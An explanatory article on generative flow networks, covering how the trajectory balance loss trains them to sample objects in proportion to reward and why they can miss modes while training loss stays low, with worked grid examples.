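# Generative flow networks as samplers proportional to reward: how trajectory balance trains them and when they miss modes

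## Sampling in proportion to a reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a machine-learning model that builds objects in small steps, such as a molecule fragment by fragment, and produces each finished object with a probability proportional to a score called its reward. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio et al., 2021) introduced the method, with drug discovery as the motivating use. *Trajectory balance* (January 2022) introduced the loss function that practitioners most often use to train GFlowNets. A perfectly trained GFlowNet samples each high-reward region in proportion to the region's total reward. In practice, GFlowNets often miss some of these regions, and the training loss can be low even when they do.

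### The task and two older approaches

Take a finite set of objects and a reward R(x) > 0 for each object x. The task is to draw objects at random so that x comes up with probability

$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} R(x').$$

The sum Z is the partition function. Scoring one object takes little compute, but computing Z requires scoring every object, and there are usually far too many. Bengio and colleagues' molecule problem has up to 10^16 states, and scoring that many at a million per second would take about 300 years. So we can know that x should appear twice as often as y without having a way to sample either at the right rate.

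Chemists can use such a sampler to find drug candidates. The reward in a drug search is typically a model's estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein. This estimate is a cheap substitute for a laboratory test, and the top-scoring molecule may well fail the real test. A varied batch of good candidates is more likely to include one that passes. In *GFlowNets*, Mila's account of a November 2023 workshop there, the researcher Tristan Deleu describes the aim as finding other molecules that are at least as good as the ones a search finds first.

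Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a program that makes a sequence of decisions, adjusts the policy (the rule for choosing the next action) to raise the average reward. The average is highest when the policy produces the best object every time. If there are only two objects, with rewards 4 and 3, a policy that maximises the average reward never produces the second, while a proportional sampler produces it three times in seven.

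Equal rewards do not reliably save the runner-up. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the probabilities of two outcomes i and j drift apart when gradient ascent raises the expected reward:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where the advantage a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. To put made-up numbers on it, let two outcomes have reward 1 and probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and let a third have reward 0 and probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good outcomes have advantage 0.2, and the two terms are 0.10 and 0.06. The outcome that was already ahead pulls further ahead. Sinha and colleagues present this as collapse even among equals, which is a little too strong: if every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing moves. Some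 worse outcome has to be present. In practice one nearly always is, and on a small grid with four equally good regions GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, put most of its probability on one of the four, even with a bonus for randomness.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard tool in statistics, is designed to sample each object x with probability R(x)/Z. In its simplest form, it proposes a small random change to the current object x and accepts the new object y with probability min(1, R(y)/R(x)). Z cancels because this probability depends only on a ratio of rewards. In the long run, the chain visits each object in proportion to its reward.

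The chain can take a very long time to sample in proportion to the reward. Suppose two groups of good objects lie on either side of a valley where the reward is a thousandth as high. The chain accepts a first step down into the valley about once in a thousand tries, and it accepts every proposal to climb back. *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions* (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025) shows that for local moves of this kind, the crossing time typically grows exponentially with the distance between the groups or with the dimension of the space. Starting one chain in each group does not solve the problem. *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (2025) points out that each chain may then describe its own group accurately while the groups' relative weights, which are also needed to sample in proportion to the reward, stay unknown.

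Unlike MCMC, a trained GFlowNet builds each sample from scratch in one short sequence of steps, independently of the previous sample, so it never has to cross a low-reward region between samples. The difficulty moves to training. According to *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021), this trade is worthwhile only if the high-reward regions share some pattern, so that a network trained on those it has visited can infer where others lie. If they are scattered at random, the paper predicts that a GFlowNet will not do significantly better than MCMC, because training would have to visit every part of the space.

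### States, trajectories and the trouble with many paths

The construction starts from an initial state s₀, such as an empty molecule or the corner cell of a grid. A state is a partial object, and an action changes it into one of its children. The parents of a state s are the states that can become s in one action. No series of actions leads back to an earlier state, so the states and actions form a directed acyclic graph. A trajectory is a sequence of states from s₀ to a finished object.

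*GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with a grid, the simplest example. The builder starts at (0,0) and can move only by increasing a coordinate. A separate stop action ends the trajectory, and the cell where the builder stops is the finished object. Because a builder can either stop at a cell or pass through it, Whitammer and colleagues split each cell into two nodes, the cell itself and a finished copy, with the stop action as the arrow between them.

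If the graph is a tree, where each state has exactly one parent, sampling in proportion to reward is simple. Each state has a value equal to the total reward of all finished objects below it, and the sampler picks a child with probability proportional to the child's value. When these probabilities are multiplied along a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel, leaving R(x)/Z. Text written left to right has this tree structure, and *One Proposal for Every Margin* (2026) notes that any graph becomes a tree if each state includes the history of how it was reached.

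Most objects of interest are not like that. A chemist can attach the same fragments in many orders and end with the same molecule. Bengio and colleagues proved what the tree recipe does in this case: it samples x with probability

$$\frac{n(x)R(x)}{\sum_{x'} n(x')R(x')},$$

where n(x) is the number of paths from s₀ to x. The proof unfolds the graph into a tree whose leaves are action sequences. An object with n(x) paths becomes n(x) separate leaves, each with reward R(x), and the recipe samples every leaf in its correct proportion. Adding up the leaves that stand for the same object gives n(x)R(x).

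The distortion can be large. On an 8-by-8 grid, 3,432 paths lead to the far corner and one to the starting cell, so with equal rewards the tree recipe would pick the far corner 3,432 times as often. The number of paths to a molecule can grow exponentially with its size, so the recipe would sample large molecules far more often than small ones just because more paths lead to them.

A related error can occur within a single step. Two different actions, such as attaching an atom at either of two mirror-image positions, may produce the same graph, and a program that counts only one of them underestimates the probability of the step. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, show that this skews atom-by-atom generation towards graphs with fewer symmetries. The problem is common, since more than half the molecules in ZINC250k, a standard chemical dataset, have more than one symmetry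 and 18% have four or more. They correct the error by rescaling the reward by the number of symmetries.

### Flow, and why conserving it gives the right sampler

GFlowNets get round the path problem by treating the graph as a network of pipes. Water enters at s₀ and leaves at the finished objects. The flow F(s→s′) is the amount that passes along one arrow, and F(s) is the amount that passes through a state. In terms of probability, flow is probability before anyone has divided it by the total. (It has no connection with normalizing flows, a family of generative models that pass random noise through invertible functions.)

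Two requirements define a valid flow for a given reward. Water is conserved, so at every state between the start and the finished objects

$$\sum_{\text{parents } s} F(s \to s') \;=\; F(s') \;=\; \sum_{\text{children } s''} F(s' \to s''),$$

and the amount that leaves at each finished object is its reward, F(x) = R(x). The flow then determines two sets of probabilities. The probability of stepping forward from s to s′, written P_F(s′ | s), is the flow along the arrow between them divided by F(s), the flow through the state that the arrow leaves. The probability of stepping back from s′ to s, written P_B(s | s′), is the same arrow's flow divided by F(s′), the flow through the state that it enters.

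The forward policy P_F generates samples by assigning a probability to each next step from a partial object. The backward policy P_B assigns a probability to each parent of a state, equal to the fraction of the state's incoming flow that comes from that parent.

Following P_F yields the right distribution, and the argument from Bengio and colleagues takes only a few lines. The claim is that the policy visits a state s with probability F(s)/F(s₀). At the start this is true, because every trajectory begins there and the ratio is 1. Now suppose it is true for all the parents of s′. The policy reaches s′ by visiting some parent and then stepping to s′, so the probability of a visit is

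$$\sum_{s} \frac{F(s)}{F(s_0)} \cdot \frac{F(s \to s')}{F(s)} = \frac{\sum_s F(s \to s')}{F(s_0)} = \frac{F(s')}{F(s_0)},$$

where the last equality is conservation. Since the graph has no loops, the claim passes from parents to children until it covers every state. At a finished object it gives R(x)/F(s₀). These probabilities must add up to 1, so F(s₀) has to equal Z, and x appears with probability R(x)/Z.

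The number of paths to an object no longer affects how often it is sampled. An object with a thousand paths still has an outflow of R(x), divided among those paths, whereas the tree recipe in effect assigns the full R(x) to each path.

The rewards alone do not determine how the paths to an object share its reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* proves that P_B can be chosen freely and that, together with the rewards, it uniquely determines the whole flow, and hence P_F. Whitammer and colleagues suggest a uniform P_B as the natural default: a state with k parents assigns probability 1/k to each. One can also train P_B along with the rest of the model.

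### A 2-by-2 grid solved exactly

The numbers in this four-cell grid example are calculated by hand, not taken from an experiment. The builder starts at (0,0), may raise either coordinate from 0 to 1, and may stop in any cell. The rewards are R(0,0) = 1, R(1,0) = 2, R(0,1) = 1 and R(1,1) = 4, which sum to Z = 8.

With uniform P_B, the calculation works backwards from the far corner. Cell (1,1) has an outflow of 4 and two parents, so each arrow into it carries 2. Cell (1,0) sends 2 to (1,1) and 2 to its stop action, so its flow is 4. Cell (0,1) sends 2 to (1,1) and 1 to its stop action, so its flow is 3. The start sends 4 to (1,0), 3 to (0,1) and 1 to its own stop action, for a total of 8, which equals the sum of the rewards. Dividing each arrow's flow by the flow of the cell it leaves gives the complete forward policy.

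| Cell | Flow through it | Probability of stopping | Probability of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 8 | 1/8 | 1/2 to (1,0), 3/8 to (0,1) |
| (1,0) | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 to (1,1) |
| (0,1) | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 to (1,1) |
| (1,1) | 4 | 1 | none |

Each cell's share of the samples is exactly R(x)/Z. To check this, we multiply the probability of reaching a cell by the probability of stopping there, a factorisation that *Routing by Reaching* (2026) uses to combine several trained GFlowNets. The policy reaches (1,1) through (1,0) with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and through (0,1) with probability 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4. It always stops there, so the cell's share is 1/4 + 1/4 = 4/8. It ends at (1,0) with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 2/8 and at (0,1) with probability 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8.

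The tree recipe goes wrong on the same grid, because (1,1) has two paths and every other cell has one.

| Finished cell | Reward | Paths | Correct probability | Tree recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| (1,1) | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Changing P_B changes the probability of each path without changing the probability of ending at each state. Suppose P_B sends all of the reward at (1,1) back through (1,0). The arrow from (0,1) to (1,1) then carries no flow, and the policy moves from the start to (1,0) with probability 3/4 and to (0,1) with probability 1/8. From (1,0) it continues to (1,1) with probability 2/3, so the probability of ending at (1,1) is still 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

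The backward policy also helps explain how GFlowNets relate to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant that rewards randomness as well as success. In its plain form, that method samples whole trajectories in proportion to the reward at their end, so it has the same n(x)R(x) bias as the tree recipe. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) established a general link between the two approaches, which researchers had thought agreed only on trees. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) extended this result by showing that adding the logarithm of P_B for each backward step to the trajectory's return removes the bias for any choice of P_B. On the small grid, the two paths to (1,1) then have weight 4 × 1/2 = 2 each instead of 4 each.

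### Modes, errors and training data

10^16 states are too many to fill in the flows by hand, so a GFlowNet uses a neural network to estimate the policy. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss that measures how badly its estimates violate some form of the balance between forward and backward flow. The exact solution is the target, but a trained sampler may fall short of it in several ways.

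The most important failure is mode collapse, in which a trained sampler gives one or more modes far less probability than their share of the reward. A mode is a separate region, or sometimes a single point, of high reward. Experimenters count modes differently, so a figure for "modes found" means little without the counting rule. Holeczek and colleagues give the example of a grid with a good region near each of its four corners, where a model finds the lower-left region and misses the other three. Although a GFlowNet is meant to sample in proportion to reward, *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) observes that training with trajectory balance can concentrate probability on the modes that are easiest to reach. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) notes that the loss can look converged while the balance conditions fail badly on modes the sampler has not discovered.

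Where the correct distribution can be computed, the L1 error measures the shortfall. It is the sum over all objects of the absolute difference between the sampler's probability and the correct one, and it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. Total variation is half of it. The tree recipe on the 2-by-2 grid has an L1 error of 1/3. A sampler that never reached (1,1) but split its samples correctly among the other three cells would have an error of 1, twice the missing cell's share. Whenever a sampler omits some objects and samples the rest in proportion, its error is twice the omitted objects' total share. Published figures may not be comparable with this sum, because Bengio and colleagues define their error as an average. Averaged evenly over a grid of 4,096 cells, the worst possible error is only about 0.0005.

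Whether a sampler ever finds a given mode depends on which trajectories it trains on. Training is on-policy when the trajectories come from the current forward policy and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as a more random version of that policy or a store of old samples. Bengio and colleagues proved that off-policy training still has the correct sampler as its optimum, provided the network is flexible enough to represent the right flow and the source gives some probability to every trajectory the correct policy could take. In their molecule experiments, they drew each action from the current policy 95% of the time and uniformly at random the other 5%. This mixture gives every such trajectory some probability, but that probability can be extremely small for a long trajectory that the current policy avoids.

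## The trajectory balance loss, step by step

Each GFlowNet loss is based on an equation that every valid flow satisfies. A neural network estimates the terms of the equation, and the loss penalises the gap between the two sides. Trajectory balance (TB) uses an equation about a whole path from the start to a finished object, whereas the two earlier losses use equations about a single state or a single step.

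### Losses that compare neighbouring states

Flow matching (FM) is the original loss from 2021. The network receives a state s and outputs an estimated flow F_θ(s→s′) for every arrow that leaves it, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. At each state between the start and the finished objects, the loss compares the flow in with the flow out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FM}(s) = \left(\log \frac{\sum_{\text{parents } s''} F_\theta(s'' \to s)}{\sum_{\text{children } s'} F_\theta(s \to s')}\right)^2.$$

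At a finished object x, the reward R(x) replaces the outflow. Bengio and colleagues first considered squaring the difference between the two sums, but flows near the start are sums over a huge number of objects while flows near the end are tiny, and it is hard for a network to output numbers on both scales. Squaring the difference between the logarithms instead gives the same loss wherever the inflow is twice the outflow. They also added a small constant, close to the smallest possible reward, to both sums so that training puts more weight on the larger flows.

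FM has to list all the parents of every state on the trajectory and run the network on each of them. Detailed balance (DB), which *GFlowNet Foundations* introduced and named after a similar condition in MCMC, avoids this sum. The network outputs a flow F_θ(s) for each state, together with a forward policy and a backward policy. That gives two ways to compute the flow along one arrow, from its tail and from its head, and they should agree:

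$$F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) = F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s').$$

The loss is again a squared log-ratio, with R(x) in place of F(x) at a finished object:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DB}(s, s') = \left(\log \frac{F_\theta(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s;\theta)}{F_\theta(s')\,P_B(s \mid s';\theta)}\right)^2.$$

If the condition holds on every arrow, flow is conserved. Summing the condition over all the parents of s′ gives the total inflow on the left and F(s′) on the right, because the backward probabilities at s′ sum to 1. For any forward policy and flows, one could solve the equation for P_B on each arrow separately, but the resulting values would sum to 1 only if the inflow at s′ equalled F(s′), so a valid backward policy cannot compensate for a mismatch between the two.

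Both losses pass reward information back one step at a time, like temporal-difference learning, the reinforcement-learning method that corrects a state's estimated value using the estimate for the next state. Suppose the program stores a separate estimate for each state, and a ten-step path ends at an object with an unexpectedly large reward. Only the comparison at the last step involves the reward, so the first visit corrects only the estimate for the state just before the end. The comparison one step earlier used the old estimate and showed no error, so correcting the preceding state takes a second visit. The correction reaches the start after about ten visits.

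Whitammer and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network is faster than this. Its states share parameters, so a correction near the end also changes the estimates near the start, and training visits the early states far more often than the late ones. Still, they designed TB to remove the delay.

### From single steps to a whole path

The TB condition follows from multiplying the DB conditions along a path s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ = x. The flow at the start is Z, so the first few conditions are

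$$Z\,P_F(s_1 \mid s_0) = F(s_1)\,P_B(s_0 \mid s_1),$$
$$F(s_1)\,P_F(s_2 \mid s_1) = F(s_2)\,P_B(s_1 \mid s_2),$$

and so on until the last one, which has F(x) = R(x) on its right-hand side. In the product, each intermediate flow appears once on the left and once on the right, and cancels. What remains is

$$Z\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t).$$

Both sides are the flow along this one path. The left side multiplies the total flow by the fraction that takes each step. The right side multiplies the flow that leaves at x by the fraction that arrived through each step, working backward. Neither side includes the flow through an intermediate state, so the network needs to output only the two policies and a single number Z_θ, its estimate of the partition function.

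The TB loss is the square of the log-ratio of the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TB}(\tau) = \delta(\tau)^2, \qquad \delta(\tau) = \log Z_\theta + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1};\theta) - \log R(x) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t;\theta).$$

A negative δ means that the forward side assigns the path too little flow, and a positive δ means too much. Training goes as follows:

1. Set up a network that outputs P_F and P_B for any state, and a separate trainable number, log Z.
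2. Start at s₀ and sample one step after another from P_F, or from a more random version of it, until the object is finished.
3. Compute the reward R(x) of the finished object.
4. Compute δ for the trajectory and square it.
5. Compute the gradient of the squared value with respect to all the parameters, including log Z, and move each parameter a small step against its gradient.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when a running average of the loss levels off.

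Whitammer and colleagues wrote the algorithm with one trajectory per update. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives the form usually used in practice, which draws a batch of trajectories from a separate behaviour policy and averages half the squared log-ratio over the batch. In both versions, step 5 treats the sampled trajectories as fixed data. The gradient omits the effect of a policy change on which trajectories are sampled next, so the trajectories can come from any source.

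### Why zero loss gives the right sampler

Suppose the loss is zero on every trajectory, so that the TB condition holds on all of them. Pick a finished object x and add up the condition over every trajectory that ends there:

$$Z \sum_{\tau \text{ to } x}\; \prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x) \sum_{\tau \text{ to } x}\; \prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t).$$

The sum on the left is the probability P(x) that the sampler produces x by any route. The sum on the right is 1. To see this, imagine walking backwards from x and choosing a parent at each state according to P_B. The graph is finite and has no loops, and s₀ is the only state without parents, so the walk must end at s₀. Each term in the sum is the probability that the walk takes one particular route, and the routes together exhaust the possibilities. Hence

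$$Z\,P(x) = R(x).$$

Summing Z·P(x) = R(x) over all objects gives Z = ΣR(x), because the probabilities P(x) sum to 1. So the learned Z is the true partition function, and the sampler generates x with probability R(x)/Z.

Conversely, a valid flow satisfies the DB condition on every arrow, so it satisfies the product of those conditions on every path, and its loss is zero. The loss can therefore reach zero if the network can represent such a flow. If the network is too small to do so, the minimum loss is above zero and the theorem does not apply.

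The rewards must also be positive, since R(x) = 0 would put a zero in the denominator of the log-ratio. Whitammer and colleagues note that small smoothing constants avoid this problem, as they do for flow matching and detailed balance.

The last condition is coverage, meaning that the source must give every trajectory some probability. Off-policy training with FM needed this too. *GFlowNet Foundations* describes what can go wrong without it. Suppose a model trains only on trajectories that P_B traces back from a dataset of good objects, all with reward 1. The model could learn to sample trajectories uniformly, including the many that lead to poor objects, because it never trained on those. The paper proposes mixing in trajectories from a source that covers the whole space.

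### One gradient step on the 2-by-2 grid

The grid from the previous section has rewards 1, 2, 1 and 4 at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). As before, the numbers are calculated by hand. The untrained policy gives every available action equal probability, and the initial estimate of Z is 1. At (0,0), the builder takes each of its three options with probability 1/3. At (1,0) and (0,1), it moves on or stops with probability 1/2 each, and at (1,1) it can only stop. P_B is uniform.

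Consider the trajectory that goes through (1,0) to (1,1) and stops. Its forward probability is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6. On the backward side, (1,1) has two parents and the other states on the path have one each, so the product of the backward probabilities is 1/2, and multiplying by the reward of 4 gives 2. The log-ratio is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{1 \times 1/6}{4 \times 1/2} = \ln\frac{1}{12} \approx -2.48,$$

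and the loss is about 6.2.

The derivative of δ² is 2δ, or about −4.97, with respect to both log Z and the log-probability of each forward step on the path. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises log Z and the probability of every step the builder took. With a learning rate of 0.1, log Z goes from 0 to 0.50, so Z goes from 1 to 1.64.

The probabilities of the actions available in a state must sum to 1, so the network outputs an unconstrained score for each action, then exponentiates and normalises the scores. Suppose for simplicity that each state has its own scores, also with a learning rate of 0.1. The probability of the step from (0,0) to (1,0) then rises from 0.33 to 0.45, and the probabilities of the alternatives, moving to (0,1) or stopping, fall to 0.27 each. At (1,0), the probability of moving to (1,1) rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The final stop at (1,1) already has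 probability 1 and cannot change. After this update, the loss on the same trajectory is about 2.2.

The exact solution from the previous section has Z = 8, a probability of 1/2 for the step to (1,0) and of 1/2 for moving on from there. The forward side is then 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 2, which equals the backward side, so the log-ratio is ln 1 = 0. The same holds on the other four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Reward × P_B | Untrained P_F | δ if Z = 1 | δ if Z = 8 | Exact P_F |
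|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at (0,0) | 1 | 1/3 | −1.10 | +0.98 | 1/8 |
| Stop at (1,0) | 2 | 1/6 | −2.48 | −0.41 | 1/4 |
| Stop at (0,1) | 1 | 1/6 | −1.79 | +0.29 | 1/8 |
| (1,1) through (1,0) | 2 | 1/6 | −2.48 | −0.41 | 1/4 |
| (1,1) through (0,1) | 2 | 1/6 | −2.48 | −0.41 | 1/4 |

Multiplying the last column by 8 gives the second column in every row.

### Learning log Z

The two δ columns for the untrained policy show why the estimate of Z matters so much early in training. The builder stops at (0,0) a third of the time but should do so only an eighth of the time. With the correct Z, δ for this trajectory would be positive and the update would lower its probability. With Z = 1, δ is negative on all five trajectories, so each update raises the probability of whichever trajectory it uses, even if that trajectory is already too common. In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, Zhang, Rainone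 and colleagues (2023) warned that a wrong estimate of log Z can reverse the direction of the gradient.

An error in log Z adds the same constant to every δ, and its effect on the policy's average gradient depends on where the trajectories come from. When they are sampled from the current policy, the constant has no effect on the expected gradient, because trajectory probabilities must sum to 1 and the gradient of their log-probability therefore averages to zero. The error then only adds noise. With off-policy trajectories, the constant's contribution no longer averages to zero, and a wrong Z can push the policy systematically in the wrong direction.

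*GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) showed that log Z acts as a baseline, a quantity that reinforcement-learning methods subtract from the return to reduce noise. Because the loss is quadratic in log Z, plain gradient descent makes log Z a running average of the values that would make δ zero on each sampled trajectory. In the grid example, that value is 2.48, and a learning rate of 0.1 moved log Z one fifth of the way there. Over many updates, log Z settles at the average of these values.

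That average depends on the policy and equals the true log Z only when the policy has reached its target, so the policy and the estimate of log Z have to improve together. If the grid's policy stayed uniform and only log Z were trained on its samples, the estimate would settle at about 1.91, which corresponds to a Z of 6.7 instead of 8.

Whitammer and colleagues found it helpful to give log Z a higher learning rate than the policy. In their grid experiments, they used 0.1 for log Z and 0.001 for the network. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that moves each parameter by roughly its learning rate per update when the gradient keeps pointing the same way. If the 10^16 molecules in the drug-discovery problem had an average reward of 1, log Z would be about 37. Starting from 0, it would need roughly 370 updates to get there at the higher rate and 37,000 at the lower one. They could not simply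 raise the network's rate, because in a search over powers of ten, 0.001 was the largest value that did not lead to rapid mode collapse. The two rates differed by a factor of ten in their bit-string experiments and by a factor of two for short proteins.

### Estimating log Z from the batch

One can also avoid learning log Z altogether. Dividing the TB condition for one trajectory by the condition for another removes Z from the equation, so a comparison between trajectories is enough. Zhang and colleagues built a loss on this idea. For each trajectory, they compute the value of log Z that would balance it,

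$$\zeta(\tau) = \log R(x) + \sum_t \log P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t) - \sum_t \log P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}),$$

and train the policies to reduce the variance of ζ across the batch. If ζ has the same value on every trajectory, the TB condition holds everywhere with that value as log Z. The method has two names, log-partition variance loss and VarGrad.

In the grid example, a batch that contains each of the five trajectories once, under the untrained policy, gives ζ values of 1.10, 2.48, 1.79, 2.48 and 2.48. Their mean is 2.07, which corresponds to a Z of about 7.9. The trajectories that stop at (0,0) and (0,1) fall below the mean, so the first update makes them less likely and the other three more likely, which is the right direction for all five. A small batch would give a noisier estimate, and a batch of one gives no signal because the variance of a single number is zero.

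Zhang and colleagues needed the batch estimate because they were training one model for many problems. Their GFlowNet assigned the operations of a computer program to processors, and each program had its own Z. Learning log Z would have required a second network to predict it for every program, which worked poorly when the values differed widely between programs. The batch estimate only requires that the trajectories being compared belong to the same program.

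*f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) replaces the variance with a more general measure of spread, so that the batch estimate works with losses other than squared error. It also shows that centring the values within a batch reduces the noise in the gradient, even when the target is already normalised and so there is no Z to estimate.

### Fixing or learning the backward policy

For a fixed P_B, exactly one forward policy brings the loss to zero. The rewards and P_B together fix the flow along every path, namely R(x) times the product of the backward probabilities. Adding up the flows of all paths that use an arrow gives the arrow's flow, and adding up those of all paths through a state gives the state's flow. The ratio of the two is P_F. No other forward policy will do, because zero loss requires Z times the product of the forward probabilities to equal those same path flows. (The exception is a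 state with zero flow, where P_F can take any value because the sampler never goes there.)

If P_B is trainable, there are many exact solutions, such as the two on the 2-by-2 grid in the previous section, and training adjusts both policies to bring δ closer to zero. In the worked example δ was negative, so the update would raise the forward probabilities along the path and lower the backward probability of returning from (1,1) to (1,0).

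Whitammer and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains why learning P_B sped up training on their larger grid. A fixed P_B leaves only one solution, which may be hard to reach, while a learned P_B lets the two policies move towards whichever solution is nearest. The resulting models tended to take all their steps in one coordinate direction before taking any in the other, perhaps because a network can represent a constant choice between going on and stopping more accurately than probabilities that vary with position.

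A fixed P_B also has practical advantages. A learned P_B should assign the same probabilities to a molecule's parents regardless of how the program numbers the atoms. This is hard to enforce, so Whitammer and colleagues kept P_B uniform in their molecule experiments. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* adds that training is more stable with a fixed P_B.

A uniform P_B gives every parent of a state the same probability, which can give the paths to that state unequal shares of its flow. On a larger grid, three paths lead to cell (2,1), one through (2,0) and two through (1,1). A uniform P_B gives half the flow to the path through (2,0) and a quarter to each of the others. To give every path the same share, P_B has to weight each parent by the number of paths that lead to it, here 1/3 for (2,0) and 2/3 for (1,1). Deleu and colleagues describe this choice as the one that makes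 the flow as random as possible. The choice among these options affects only how easily the network learns.

### Faster credit, noisier gradients

In TB, a surprising reward at the end of a trajectory changes the probabilities of the first and last steps in the same update. This is because the log-ratio δ contains the reward, and the derivative of the loss with respect to every step's log-probability is 2δ. The drawback is that correct steps receive the same push as wrong ones.

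Suppose the builder follows the exact solution on the small grid, including the first step, except that at (1,0) it stops with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2 and moves on with probability 3/4. On the trajectory that stops at (1,0), the forward side is 8 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1 and the backward side is 2, so δ is −0.69 and the update raises the probability of the first step. On the trajectory that continues to (1,1), the forward side is 3 and the backward side is still 2, so δ is +0.41 and the update lowers that probability. With correct flow estimates, the DB error on the first step would be zero, so DB would not change its probability.

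These opposite pushes partly cancel over many samples, but within a batch they are noise. The noise grows with trajectory length, since an error at any step affects the update for every step. Whitammer and colleagues list high gradient variance as a possible limitation of TB in difficult environments. Subtrajectory balance (SubTB) is a compromise between DB and TB that applies the same condition to pieces of a trajectory.

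A second imbalance arises when trajectories differ in length. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) observes that the loss sums more log-probabilities for long trajectories, so their squared losses tend to be larger, in both TB and the variance version. Long trajectories can then dominate a batch. The paper divides each squared loss by the trajectory's length. A loss of zero stays zero after the division, so the correct sampler is still the optimum.

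TB takes less compute than FM because it evaluates the policies once per state on the path, whereas FM must also evaluate the network on all of each state's parents. For molecules, Whitammer and colleagues measured a speedup of up to five times, though the gain appeared to be smaller on newer hardware.

### Trees, and the link to reinforcement learning

When the graph is a tree, as in text written left to right, every state has one parent and P_B is always 1. The backward product disappears and the loss becomes

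$$\mathcal{L}_{TB}(\tau) = \left(\log \frac{Z_\theta \prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1};\theta)}{R(x)}\right)^2.$$

On a tree, the trajectory balance loss trains the model to generate x with probability R(x)/Z. The detailed balance (DB) and flow matching (FM) losses are then identical to each other and equivalent to soft Q-learning, an algorithm for entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.

On other graphs, this kind of reinforcement learning needs the P_B correction from the previous section. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, the corrected reward is log P_B(s|s′) for each step from s to s′ and log R(x) for finishing at x, and the bonus for randomness has a weight of 1. The optimal value of a state s, which is the best total of rewards and bonuses obtainable from s onward, is then log F(s).

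We can check this on the small grid. In entropy-regularised learning, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its options' values. The value of (1,1) is log 4. From (1,0), moving to (1,1) has value log 1/2 + log 4 = log 2, and stopping also has value log 2. The value of (1,0) is therefore log(2 + 2) = log 4, which is the logarithm of the flow of 4 through that state. The link to entropy-regularised learning also gives a theoretical reason for the logarithms in the GFlowNet losses, which earlier papers had justified only on numerical grounds.

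The weight must be 1 because, with any other weight and the same step rewards, the optimal policy does not sample in proportion to R. According to *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, reinforcement learning did badly in the original GFlowNet comparisons partly because Bengio and colleagues used other weights and gave no reward for the intermediate steps.

The losses also have counterparts in reinforcement learning. When P_B is fixed and trajectories come from the current policy, the average gradient of TB with respect to the forward policy is, up to a constant factor, an ordinary policy gradient with log Z as the baseline. It is also the gradient of a KL divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. Deleu and colleagues proved that with the corrected rewards, TB equals, up to a constant factor, the loss of the 2017 reinforcement-learning algorithm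 Path Consistency Learning applied to complete trajectories. This result does not require on-policy data. DB corresponds in the same way to soft Q-learning.

The experimental results were consistent with the proofs. On each of six datasets of evolutionary trees, the correlation between a tree's log-probability under the trained sampler and its log-reward differed by at most 0.04 between TB and Path Consistency Learning. TB is therefore closer to reinforcement learning than it first appeared.

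## How a sampler can miss modes while its loss stays small

Exact sampling requires zero loss on every trajectory, but we measure the loss only on the trajectories we draw, usually from the current policy or one close to it. A mode that this policy almost never reaches adds almost nothing to the average loss, even if the balance condition fails badly there.

### Never found, lost, or wrongly weighted

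A sampler can fail on a mode in three ways. It may never find the mode, so no update uses the mode's reward. It may find the mode, but later updates may lower the mode's probability until it stops appearing in the training data. Or it may keep producing the mode, but too often or too rarely.

The average loss increases when the sampler gives the wrong weights to modes it visits regularly, because the log-ratio is higher on trajectories to an over-sampled mode than on trajectories to an under-sampled one. Once a mode has stopped appearing, the loss is the same whether the sampler lost it or never found it. A log of every high-reward object seen during training would distinguish these cases, but it wouldn't show the modes' weights, and lost modes would still count as successes. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) found in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* that the number of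 high-reward objects visited during training is a poor guide to whether the final sampler has the right distribution.

### Two modes, one of them almost invisible

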